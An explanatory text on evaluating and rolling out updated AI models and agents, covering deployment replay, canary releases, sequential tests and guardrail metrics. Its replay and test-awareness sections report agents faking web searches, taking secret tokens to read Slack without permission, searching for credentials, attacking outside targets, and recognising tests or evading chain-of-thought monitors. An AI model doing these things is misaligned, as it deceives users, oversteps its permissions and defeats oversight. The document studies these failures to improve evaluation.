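A log of what the current agent did can supply some of the simulated results, but only until the candidate acts differently. Suppose a user asks for a fix to a failing test. The current agent opened the test file and then edited the program's parser, and the log contains the result of each step. The candidate opens the same test file, so the recorded result still fits. Then it opens a settings file that the current agent never read, and the log has no result for that step. If the candidate edits that file, later results in the log may not apply, because they were recorded without the edit.

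The simplest way around this is a *single-step comparison*. The developer gives the candidate the real history up to some point and records the next action it proposes, without running it. The history is therefore always accurate. But small differences are hard to judge, since two good agents may read the same files in a different order. The current agent's earlier steps may also prevent mistakes the candidate would have made alone. And rare errors add up over a long task. If an agent takes a harmful step 0.1% of the time, independently at each step, then about 18% of its 200-step tasks will contain at least one.

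In a *sandbox replay*, the developer restores a copy of the original files and lets the candidate do the whole task there. This works well for code that runs on one machine, because the candidate's edits take effect in the copy. It works less well when the task depends on a colleague's reply, a live website or a company database, which the developer may not be able to reproduce.

A developer can also replay large numbers of past conversations to estimate how often a new model will misbehave. Like a single-step comparison, this starts from a real history, but the new model completes its whole next turn, which for an agent may include many tool calls.

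### Replaying production conversations

OpenAI calls its version of this *deployment simulation*, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The team takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the candidate model write the next response. An automated audit searches the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour. Another model then grades every response for each known kind, which gives a predicted rate for each. After release, the team runs the same graders on real traffic to check the predictions.

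The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve models. It left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attachments, so the results are weak evidence about those.

The team compared replay with OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts, which come from conversations where earlier models misbehaved. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, the team also compared replay with assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Replay did better in 11 of 20 categories but was no better on average. It was more useful when rates changed,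 giving the closer estimate for 8 of the 11 that moved by a factor of at least 1.5.

Its worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, they replayed GPT-5.4's conversations using GPT-5.4 itself. The replayed rates should have matched the real ones, but some were still far off, so the fault lay mainly in the replay system. Without that fault, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. Other developers could run the same check, since a replay that can't reproduce the current model's behaviour is unlikely to predict the next model's.

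The audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. That is encouraging, but calculator hacking is a single, fairly common fault that the team already knew about. Rare failures are much harder to find this way. If a disaster happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including one. Replay also can't cover requests that people will make only after a new model gives them new abilities to use.

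Researchers outside the company can do a rougher version with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues found that predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Replaying WildChat also identified which of two models would misbehave less in about 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. That might be enough for an outside check on a large change, but probably not on a small nightly update.

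### Simulating the tools

For agents, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A second language model simulated the tools by generating the result of each call. The team gave this simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. The simulator could run many commands in the copied code and return the real output.

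To measure realism, the team showed a judge model the real continuation of a task and a simulated one, and had it pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated version only 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help, and 49.5% of the time when it had all the extra help. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge could not tell them apart. But a convincing result can still be wrong. If the simulator invents a successful database query that would have failed in reality, the judge may not detect the error, and the candidate never has to handle the failure.

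In September 2026, OpenAI used the method on a new release, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model, describes how OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks with both Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Without asking permission, Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

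Both models did the same tasks, so the difference can't come from Astra getting easier ones. Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol, although most other kinds of misbehaviour became rarer, and a single total would have hidden this increase. But OpenAI could use only tasks whose files and conversation it could recover, and these may differ from the tasks that depend most on outside systems.

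### Models that recognise tests

A replay may mislead if the model can detect that it is one. This became a practical problem in 2025, when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated assessment (Nolan, 2025, *I think you're testing me*). A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would pass a release gate and then behave differently with users.

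Williams and colleagues measured how much realistic conversations help. They recorded GPT-5.2's behaviour in real use, in replays and in ordinary tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 then judged whether each transcript came from a test. They also searched the reasoning the model writes before answering (its *chain of thought*) for *metagaming*, which means thinking about how someone will grade or monitor it.

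| Transcripts | Judged to be a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 29.06% |

Models could identify most of the tests from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Replay removes these clues because it uses requests from real people. For GPT-5.2 in ordinary chat, this was enough to bring all the signs that it recognized a test close to their level in real use.

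Newer agents are more likely to notice that they are being tested. In the Codex replay, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra had fewer flags because it knew it was being tested, but Astra may have recognized some tests without writing that down. OpenAI also found that Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes in its chain of thought.

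The realism score for this replay was 42.6%, a little below the 50% that would make it indistinguishable from real work. The judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, and a more capable model such as Astra may detect flaws that Sol misses. Single-step comparisons are less exposed to this problem because everything in the model's context before its first action is real, and signs of a simulator can appear only from the first tool result onward.

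Outside evaluators had similar trouble with tests built from invented scenarios. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra said it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, up from 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra hard hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It often considered that the targets might be simulated, which they were, so it might have held back from real ones. But models from other companies have wrongly described parts of a real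 system as simulated before going beyond their instructions, so an agent's belief that it is in a test offers little protection.

The trend continued with the next release. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) include more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did, and a greater ability to evade monitors of its chain of thought in some tests. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz doubts that equal scores mean equal safety when the newer model is better at spotting tests, and expects future versions to recognise them every time unless OpenAI changes course.

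### Shadowing an agent that learns

A replay has to restore a learning agent's memory store as it was when the user made the request. If the agent had 200 notes at that point, the candidate needs the same 200, just as OpenAI's simulator needs the code from the right day. The candidate should also write to its own copy of the store. If it saved notes to the live store, the current agent would read them, and the shadow run would affect users.

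A developer who also trains on production conversations, as Cursor does, should replay only conversations held out of that training.

Replay fits the pace of such agents better than live shadowing. Uber's shadow runs took days or weeks, while Cursor may ship a new snapshot after five hours. A developer with enough computers can replay a month of stored conversations in parallel within those five hours. But replaying one turn can't show how the agent will later use what it has just learned. Two versions might give a user the same answer today but save different notes about it, and the difference would appear only when the agent used those notes in a later task.

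## Canary releases and automatic stopping

In a *canary release*, the new snapshot makes real decisions for a small share of traffic, and engineers watch the results before giving it more. This lets them see how people react to the new snapshot, which a shadow deployment cannot show because users don't see the new snapshot's output. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground to warn them of poisonous gas.

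### How a staged rollout works

The team randomly assigns a share of users, such as 1%, to the canary group, which gets the new version. As in an A/B test, it also picks a comparison group that stays on the current version over the same hours. Then it sets a stopping rule, for example to return to the current version if failed payments become 10% more common in the canary group than in the comparison group. If the team has collected enough data and the rule hasn't triggered, it moves to the next stage, perhaps 5% of users, then 25%, then everyone.

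Suppose a service handles a million payments an hour, a faulty snapshot makes one in ten fail, and engineers take 20 minutes to notice. About 33,000 payments would fail in a full release, compared with about 330 if a canary handled 1% of payments. But a small canary provides less data in the same time, so subtle faults take longer to find.

Uber automated this process years ago for new features in its apps. An engineer chose the users, the start date and the number of days, and the system compared crashes, frozen screens and steps such as requesting a trip. It then continued the rollout or reverted the feature. Uber reported that thousands of rollouts had run without supervision, twice as fast as before. By October 2025, its machine-learning platform was releasing every new model version gradually by default, with automatic rollback.

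### Meta's ads experiments

In October 2025, two Meta engineers, Lees and Martin Montull, described a more elaborate system for ads in *Experimenting with AI-driven Systems*. They report that Meta runs thousands of ads experiments at once, each in one of four states: draft, canary, running or stopped.

A draft first has to pass an offline validator, which runs the model on labelled training data, checks its features and estimates how much computing power it will need. The validator can block the experiment. The canary then runs in an isolated region. Meta's system retrieves candidate ads, ranks them and holds an auction, and each region has its own servers for all three steps. If a new model overloads the ranking servers in one region, the others can keep working.

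Meta gives each experiment a risk score before running it in full. Meta (2025) describes a risk score for code changes, in which a fine-tuned language model reads a proposed change and predicts how likely it is to cause an incident. The score for ads experiments may work differently. The experiment then spreads gradually across the regions, with health checks during the rollout, while Meta monitors the ads model's predictions and its effect on business metrics. The engineers also list a "Big Red Button", presumably an emergency stop, among the ways to limit damage quickly. When thousands of experiments are running together, stopping many at once may be quicker than finding the one at fault.

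The engineers' slides give no thresholds and no count of the faults each step caught. They are good evidence of which safeguards Meta thought it needed, but not of how well those safeguards work.

### How much traffic a canary needs

The amount of data a canary needs depends mostly on how small a change the team wants to detect. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as a click, a common rule for the number of observations in each group is

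n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²,

where p is the usual rate and δ is the smallest change worth detecting. If 2% of showings lead to a click and the team wants to detect a change of 0.1 percentage points, n is 16 × 0.02 × 0.98/0.001², or about 314,000 showings per group.

The 16 comes from the conventional choice to detect a real change 80% of the time and raise a false alarm in 5% of harmless releases. Meeting both targets requires the change to be about 2.8 standard errors. The difference between two measured rates has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n), so solving for n involves squaring 2.8 and doubling the result, which gives 15.7.

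Because δ is squared, detecting a change half as large takes four times the data. Stripe's fraud model wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments, and detecting a rise to 0.11% would take about 1.6 million legitimate payments per group. By contrast, fewer than 200 observations per group would usually reveal a bug that raised a failure rate from 2% to 10%.

A team can expose fewer people by making the comparison group much larger than the canary, which roughly halves the data needed from the canary. Checking the results continuously increases the data needed. Uber's old guide gave a figure of about 18,000 users, across both groups, to rule out a 3% change in a metric with an average of 0.8. If that metric was a proportion and the change was relative, the simple rule gives only about 8,900. Part of the difference may come from using a test that lets engineers check the results at any time.

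### Looking early without false alarms

Few teams want to wait for 314,000 observations while a bad snapshot loses money, so engineers check the results as they arrive. With an ordinary test, this raises the false-alarm rate, because random variation can cross the threshold at any look, and a team that stops at the first crossing never sees the difference shrink back. At the 5% level, twenty looks at separate sets of data would give at least one false alarm 64% of the time, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64. When each look instead adds new data to the old, the rate rises more slowly, but it still rises with every look.

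Netflix had this problem with its software canaries, because developers kept rerunning tests designed to be run once. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) simulated 100 releases in which the two versions were identical. They ran each test after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per version. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the releases, and their *sequential test* raised none.

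A sequential test uses a wider margin of error, which holds at every look at once. The Netflix test estimates what share of videos start within one second, two seconds and every other possible delay. For n observations and a false-alarm rate of α, the margins around those shares are

- one look: √(ln(2/α)/(2n))
- unlimited looks: 0.85 × √((ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α))/n)

With 5,000 observations and α = 0.05, the first margin is 1.9 percentage points and the second is 3.9. Shrinking the second to 1.9 points would take roughly four times as much data, but using it lets the team stop as soon as a large fault becomes clear.

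In one real canary, the test detected slower starts after about 65 seconds. In another, it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing on several types of device. Netflix's earlier method would have needed at least 30 minutes. Comparing every delay, not just the average, also helps protect people with slow connections, for whom a further delay is worse. The test can also end a harmless canary once it shows that any difference is smaller than a chosen tolerance.

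Traffic that changes over the day complicates tests that count errors. *Anytime-Valid Inference For Multinomial Count Data*, by Lindon and Malek, describes a later Netflix method that handles this by comparing each version's share of the errors. If both versions get equal traffic and are equally reliable, each new error is equally likely to come from either one at any time of day.

Tests that allow unlimited looks at the data are wasteful if the team will decide by a fixed date anyway, because they also guard against false alarms long after that date. *Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative from Meta with a built-in deadline. From day 5, the method estimates each day how likely the experiment is to succeed by the deadline. It recommends a launch if the probability is high enough and abandons the change if it is low enough. On about 2,000 experiments,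 the method cut the average length from 14 days to 8.

The Meta method also corrects for measuring the same users every day. If the results of any two days had a correlation of 0.2, two weeks of data would contain only about as much information as four independent days. Without the correction, the test would understate the uncertainty and raise more false alarms.

Eight days is still too long for a model that retrains every night. A nightly canary can catch crashes and wildly wrong predictions, but it will usually miss small losses in quality.

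The canary's delay also has a downside, because the old model keeps serving most people while the world changes. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 13 data streams, eight real and five partly synthetic. When retraining was penalized no more than a single wrong prediction, removing the canary, and with it the ability to roll back, improved the overall result on 11 of the 13. But the score counted every wrong prediction equally, so the result is weak evidence about a canary's value against rare disasters. An ads company, for example, might accept slightly staler predictions to avoid one night of hundredfold overcharging.

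### What triggers a rollback

An automatic rollback needs a measure that becomes reliable within minutes. Uber lists three for its models: error rate, response time and processor use. If any crosses its threshold, the system returns to the last good version. Uber also watches prediction quality during a rollout, but does not list it as an automatic trigger.

A model whose objective has drifted can pass all three tests. A news feed snapshot that has moved a little further towards clickbait responds as quickly as the old one, uses the same computing power and returns no errors. Adding clicks as a trigger wouldn't help, because clicks would go up. To stop this snapshot, the team would need a guardrail metric that gets worse when the feed does, such as the number of complaints or hidden posts.

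A trigger can also alert a person instead of stopping the release. *AgentX* (2026) describes a recommendation system in which AI agents run the experiments. The system blocks changes that severely harm a guardrail metric, sends those that do moderate harm for review, and only records changes in some other metrics. Reviewers may approve moderate harm if the benefit is large enough. This keeps noise from causing good changes to be rejected, but it is risky when the benefit is measured by a proxy. A team could approve a series of changes that each bring a large gain in clicks and do moderate harm, and still end up with the clickbait feed.

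People also delay acting after a stopping rule triggers, often to wait for guardrail metrics to settle. Perini and colleagues point out that collecting more data after a signal to abandon a change gives a useless change more chances to look good. They propose that an automated agent carry out the decision and wait only if a data-quality check chosen in advance fails.

### Groups that share training data

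A live comparison can mislead even with plenty of data, because the two versions often learn from the same log. Suppose version A shows some people new videos to test whether they are good, while version B always shows the videos with the best record so far. A makes some bad recommendations while testing. B learns from the results without having to make those recommendations itself, so it looks better. If the company then gives B all the traffic, nobody is shown the new videos and the recommendations get worse.

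In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call this effect *symbiosis bias* and report signs of it on a large recommender. In their experiment, people in some countries got a version that promoted recent content. People in the other countries kept the old version but also began to watch more recent content, especially where their tastes overlapped with the first group's. The analysis compared countries before and during the test, so something else could explain part of the pattern. In the worst cases of a separate simulation, an ordinary A/B test overstated how often people accepted recommendations by nearly ten times.

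Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, worked out when the bias reverses the result for simple algorithms that repeatedly choose among options with unknown rewards. Sharing data can make the worse algorithm look better if it explores too little, but not if it explores too much, because the rewards it loses by experimenting still count against it.

They also propose a check for staged rollouts. If the average result across all users falls as the apparent winner's share grows from 5% to 25% to 50%, the apparent winner is probably the worse version. The average could also fall because of a holiday or a news event, so a team would want to see the pattern more than once.

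Brennan and colleagues compare three ways to separate the groups, and discuss a fourth from earlier research:

| Design | How it separates the versions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training data | Each version trains only on its own users' responses | Both versions have less to learn from |
| Clusters | People with similar tastes, such as those in one country, get the same version | Less precise results, and some influence still leaks across |
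| Separate users and items | Each version has its own users and its own part of the catalogue | Less data and fewer items to recommend |
| Weighted training | Each version gives less weight to data it would probably not have collected itself | The team has to estimate those probabilities |

A canary version that serves 1% of users and trains only on their data is at a disadvantage against an old version that trains on data from the other 99%. A fairer comparison trains the old algorithm only on data from a second group, also 1% of users, and excludes everyone else. Both versions will then perform worse than they would at full scale, possibly by different amounts.

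The bias grows as the versions learn from each other, so a canary that ends before either version retrains avoids most of it. The bias matters more in comparisons that span many updates, as those of learning agents usually do.

### Rare harms in agents

A recommender's mistakes are mostly small and frequent, but an agent with access to files, email or payments could do serious damage in a single task. Lonkar (2026) notes in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* that a rollback restores the agent's configuration but cannot reverse its earlier actions on external systems. If an agent deletes a customer's only copy of a database during a 1% canary, stopping the canary won't restore the data.

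Even a long run without harm is weak evidence that harm is very rare. If each task has an independent probability p of harm, the chance that n tasks all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n tasks without harm give 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 such tasks, the rate could still be 1 in 333. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tasks without harm. OpenAI's replay of 54,218 coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra could have ruled out only rates above about 1 in 18,000, even if the monitor had flagged nothing.

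These figures assume that the developer notices every harm. If a monitor catches only half, the number of tasks needed doubles to 600,000. Comparing two versions takes even more data. Detecting a rise in harm from 1 to 2 in 100,000 tasks would take about 2.4 million tasks per group, by the earlier rule with the average of the two rates as p.

Developers can therefore get more from a canary release by monitoring common warning signs. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, suggests automatic rollback after alerts about leaked data or an abnormal pattern of tool calls. If an agent searches for passwords it doesn't need in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, a developer could detect a doubling of that rate with about 24,000 tasks per group. However, some serious harms may occur without any such warning sign.

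*Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes trying new agent behaviour first in new workflows with little traffic, then extending it to established ones. Starting a canary in a low-traffic workflow limits the damage from an early mistake, but with so few tasks, a 1-in-100,000 failure is unlikely to show up.

### When updates outpace the canary

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a guide to testing language-model applications, recommends sending 5–10% of traffic to a changed prompt for 24–48 hours. Cursor may ship a new snapshot of its coding agent every five hours, so four more snapshots would arrive before a 24-hour canary finished.

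Suppose a similar agent handles a million tasks a day and gives each new snapshot 5% of them. In five hours, the canary completes about 10,400 tasks, enough to rule out harm rates above roughly 1 in 3,500. Reaching 300,000 tasks would take six days, during which about 29 snapshots would be released.

Holding each snapshot for a day before training the next would weaken Cursor's method. Jackson and colleagues want the training data to come from the model they are training, because older data makes training harder and raises the risk of over-optimising. If they kept training during the canary, each new snapshot would build on several that nobody had finished checking.

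An agent that changes its own memory has a similar problem within a single canary, because the notes it saves may make it a different agent by the end. Lonkar's framework requires a developer to freeze a candidate before testing it, and to collect a new sample if the candidate changes in response to the results. Lonkar's work consists of theory and a simulation, so nobody yet knows how practical this rule is for a working agent.

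Frequent updates also make it more likely that a harmful version will pass the canary. Suppose one update in 20 is harmful, and the canary wrongly passes 5% of the harmful ones. With an update every five hours, there are 144 updates in a 30-day month, and the chance that at least one harmful version passes is about 30%.

Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, control this risk by making the test stricter with each update. They cap the chance of ever approving a bad version, at 0.5% in their experiments, and give update number r a share of that chance proportional to 1/r². The shares never add up to more than the cap, however many updates follow. In two experiments, Claude Sonnet 5.5 repeatedly proposed changes to an AI system that analyses data. The system's rate of false positive conclusions reached 9.8% and 18.3% without the tests,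 but stayed below 5% with them.

Sun and colleagues could simulate as many datasets as they needed, but a developer who has to wait for real tasks would find the method slow. Even with a looser total error budget of 5%, ruling out a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 350,000 harm-free tasks for the first update and 1.3 million for the 144th.

### Comparing a stream of updates with an old snapshot

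Another possible remedy is to test the stream of updates as a whole. A developer gives one group of users each new snapshot as it arrives and keeps another group on an old one. Each new snapshot is soon replaced, but data for comparing the two groups continues to accumulate across snapshots.

Comparing the latest snapshot with the original is much better at finding slow drift than comparing consecutive snapshots. Suppose an agent takes an unwanted shortcut in 2% of tasks, and each update adds 0.01 percentage points. Detecting the change between two consecutive snapshots would take about 31 million tasks per group. After 144 updates, the rate is 3.44%, and detecting the difference from the original takes about 2,000 tasks per group. The agent in the earlier example would complete that many in its canary within an hour.

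Six days without harm would show that the average rate of harm across 29 snapshots was probably below 1 in 100,000 tasks, but it would be much weaker evidence that the newest snapshot is safe. If the first 28 were harmless and the latest caused harm in 1 of every 5,000 tasks, there would be a 12% chance of seeing no harm in its first five hours. The developer therefore also needs to break the results down by snapshot, although each snapshot has only a few hours of data.

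*Always-On Experimentation* (Sandoval, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes a statistical method for part of this problem. The experiment runs indefinitely, and a team can add or remove versions at any time, compare each with a permanent control group, and limit the share of its discoveries that are false. The method reassigns people whenever the set of versions changes, so it suits quick comparisons better than effects that build up in the same person over months. It also can't make up for the limited data from a version that lasts five hours.

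The old snapshot also becomes outdated. A coding agent from six months ago may fail only because it doesn't know a new software library, and comparing against it can then hide a decline in the current agent's judgement. Lonkar's framework lets a developer replace the reference version after testing the replacement against it, but the losses each test permits add up over many replacements, as they do at a nightly release gate.

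The developer should also keep the old group's tasks out of training. The old snapshot no longer learns, so the new ones can't affect it, but they could learn from its behaviour and stay closer to it than they would after a full release. Cursor would lose little by excluding these tasks, since it already prefers data from its current model.

A developer could combine the two approaches by running a short canary on every snapshot to catch crashes and common warning signs, and continually comparing new snapshots with an old one to catch drift. Ruling out a harm that occurs once in 100,000 tasks would still take 300,000 canary tasks per snapshot, or 1.44 million a day with a new snapshot every five hours. A developer with less traffic than that would have to update less often or limit what a new snapshot can do with its tools.

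## Guardrail metrics and long-term holdouts

Checking a canary release only for clicks, errors and response times won't stop a news feed from drifting towards clickbait. To prevent that, the team has to choose *guardrail metrics* in advance. These are quantities, such as the share of users who come back the following week, that an update must not worsen beyond a set margin, whatever it improves elsewhere. Some losses take months to appear, so companies also keep a *holdout group* of users on an older version and compare them with everyone else.

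### Choosing metrics and margins

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the decision rule Spotify was using at the time. A team picks one or more *success metrics*, which it hopes the update will raise, and guardrail metrics, which the update might damage. In the paper's example, the team wants people to play more minutes of music and uses podcast minutes as a guardrail, because people might play more music only by listening to fewer podcasts. The team also watches for clear harm in any metric, including the share of users whose app crashes, and checks that the experiment itself is sound.

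Spotify's system recommended a release only if at least one success metric improved, every guardrail passed, no metric became significantly worse, and the checks on the experiment found no problems.

The company sets the margin for each guardrail by judging how large a fall in that metric it would accept. It might tolerate a 1% fall in podcast listening but only a 0.1% fall in paying subscribers. As with a canary, halving the margin requires about four times as many users in the test.

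### The non-inferiority test

An ordinary test asks whether there is convincing evidence of harm. That suits a guardrail badly, since a small experiment will rarely find convincing evidence of anything. A *non-inferiority test* reverses the burden of proof. The team starts from the assumption that the loss is at least as large as the margin, and releases the update only if the data rule that out. In practice, the confidence interval must exclude any loss larger than the margin:

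measured change − 1.645 × standard error > −margin.

The factor 1.645 limits the chance of passing an update whose true loss equals the margin to 5%.

Suppose 60% of users come back the following week, and the team will accept a fall of up to 0.5 percentage points. The team gives the new version to 120,000 users and compares them with 120,000 others, so the standard error of the difference is 0.2 points. The return rate is 0.1 points lower with the new version. The lower end of the interval is −0.1 − 1.645 × 0.2, or −0.43 points, which is within the 0.5-point limit, so the update passes.

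With 30,000 users in each group, the standard error would be 0.4 points and the lower end of the confidence interval would be −0.76, so an update with the same measured fall would fail. It would have passed an ordinary test, because the fall would not have been statistically significant.

An update can also pass while doing harm that is small but statistically significant. With 4.8 million users per group, a fall of 0.1 points would be more than three standard errors but still well inside the margin. Spotify's separate check for significant harm would block that update, while a team that uses only the margin would release it.

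### What many guardrails do

Schultzberg and colleagues show that each guardrail can keep the usual 5% error rate. An update has to pass every guardrail, so adding more doesn't make a bad update more likely to get through. Success metrics need a correction because an update only has to improve one of them. With five independent success metrics, a useless update would have a 23% chance of appearing to improve at least one, so Spotify divided the 5% among them.

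Adding guardrails makes a test more likely to block good updates. Teams often plan a test so that an update with no effect on a guardrail passes it 80% of the time. With ten independent guardrails, an update that affects none of them passes all ten only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the time. The pass rate is higher when the metrics rise and fall together, as they often do.

To restore the 80%, Schultzberg and colleagues divide the permitted 20% failure rate by the number of guardrails plus one. With ten guardrails, each test may wrongly fail a good update only 1.8% of the time. In the example of returning users, that takes about 270,000 users per group instead of 120,000. Spotify's full rule needs slightly more users, to allow for false alarms from its other checks. A team with little traffic therefore has a good reason to keep its list of guardrails short, though this leaves the metrics not on the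 list unprotected.

Like nightly release gates, guardrails allow slow decline. An update that truly lowers the return rate by 0.1 points would pass the larger test about 91% of the time, and ten such updates would lower it by a full point. Comparing users who received all ten updates with users who received none would reveal the drop.

### How Google measured ad blindness

Google's search ads group developed an influential design for such long comparisons more than a decade ago. Showing more ads on a results page may immediately increase ad clicks. Over the following weeks, people who keep seeing poor ads may learn to skip them, which the engineers call *ads blindness*, while good ads can have the opposite effect. A one-week test captures the initial rise but little of this learning.

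Running the test for longer doesn't solve the problem by itself, because after three months the difference between the groups combines the effect of the new page with the effect of changed habits. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that the effect of the page is usually much larger and shifts with the season and with other updates. They found it basically impossible to correct for those shifts with a statistical model.

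The experiment was changed so that both groups see the same page after the treatment ends. Suppose the control group then clicks on 10% of ads and the group that had been seeing extra ads clicks on 9.5%. The pages are identical, so the difference must come from what people experienced earlier.

That answer comes only at the end, so the engineers added a second comparison. Each day they showed the new page to a fresh random sample of browsers, identified by cookies, for that day only. On day 60, they could compare people who had been seeing the new page for 60 days with people who had hardly ever seen it. Both groups saw the same page that day, so the gap between them showed how much the first group had learned so far.

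The team plotted this gap for ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, people's willingness to click settled at a new level along a roughly exponential curve, and one learning rate fitted all ten. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the change was driven by the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, with quality measured by the ads' relevance and the pages they led to. Google built a model that predicts the long-term effect from measures available early, and used it to judge later experiments. Each data point took a study of about three months, so the team had very few.

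Based on these results, Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to give more weight to people's satisfaction after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues describe as good for both users and the business.

Long-lived cookies may belong to unusual users, since many people delete theirs. The engineers thought this was an unlikely explanation, because there would be no reason for such a bias to follow ad quality so closely.

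It is less clear how far the result extends beyond search. In a University of Warwick working paper, Stalinski describes a field experiment in which hiding 82% of ads on a social media platform raised the time people spent there by only 6%. The two findings are compatible, since people may tolerate ads they have learned to ignore. But a company that measured only time spent would see little reason to cut its ads.

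Averages over active users can also hide the people who leave, as with the LT7 retention measure. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) simulates a streaming service that inserts an ad between streams. The simulation starts from 14 days of clicks by 41,768 real users and adds an early rise in clicks and a faster loss of users. Clicks per active user rose by 0.32 in the first week and by only 0.02 in the long run, which looks harmless. But the total number of clicks the service could expect from each user fell by 0.70, because more people had left. The simulation shows that both usual measures, the first-week and long-run changes in clicks per active user, can miss such a loss, though the researchers built the loss into it.

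### How often short tests mislead

Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, asked 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities whether short experiments nearly always give the right answer, which would make long ones less important. Most thought it rare for a change to help at first and harm later, or the reverse. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests. Microsoft looked for an experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction, but found none.

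This evidence has gaps. Two months is not very long, and companies stop tests that look bad, so they seldom learn whether an early loss would have turned into a gain. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

More importantly for objective drift, the known reversals often involve the quality of content:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed quality terms from its ranking, including one against clickbait | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Less overall activity after two years |
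| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |

A team that relied on the early result would have chosen wrongly each time. A feed trained on clicks tends to promote clickbait, so the overall 95% is not very reassuring here.

Even when a short test gets the direction of an effect right, it may underestimate the size. Participants reported that a ranking change takes about a month to reach half of its final effect on how many people use a social media site each day. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a one-week test measures about 15% of it. At Pandora, an internet radio company, a change in advertising could have more than twice as large an effect after a year as after two months.

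Companies therefore look for early measures that predict later ones. The experts thought the simplest early measure, the short-run value of the metric the company cares about, was often hard to beat. One of them warned that an early measure stops being a good predictor once a team tries to raise it directly. For example, if activity after 7 days has predicted activity after 60, a team can send everyone a notification on day 7 and raise activity that day without raising it on day 60.

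A platform-wide holdout can measure the combined effect of many updates. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes one that Facebook uses for this purpose, a group of users who receive none of the changes under test. Collis and colleagues used the group for a nine-year study of advertising. Holdouts take engineering work and deny some people real improvements, but Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment.

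### Creators and satisfaction

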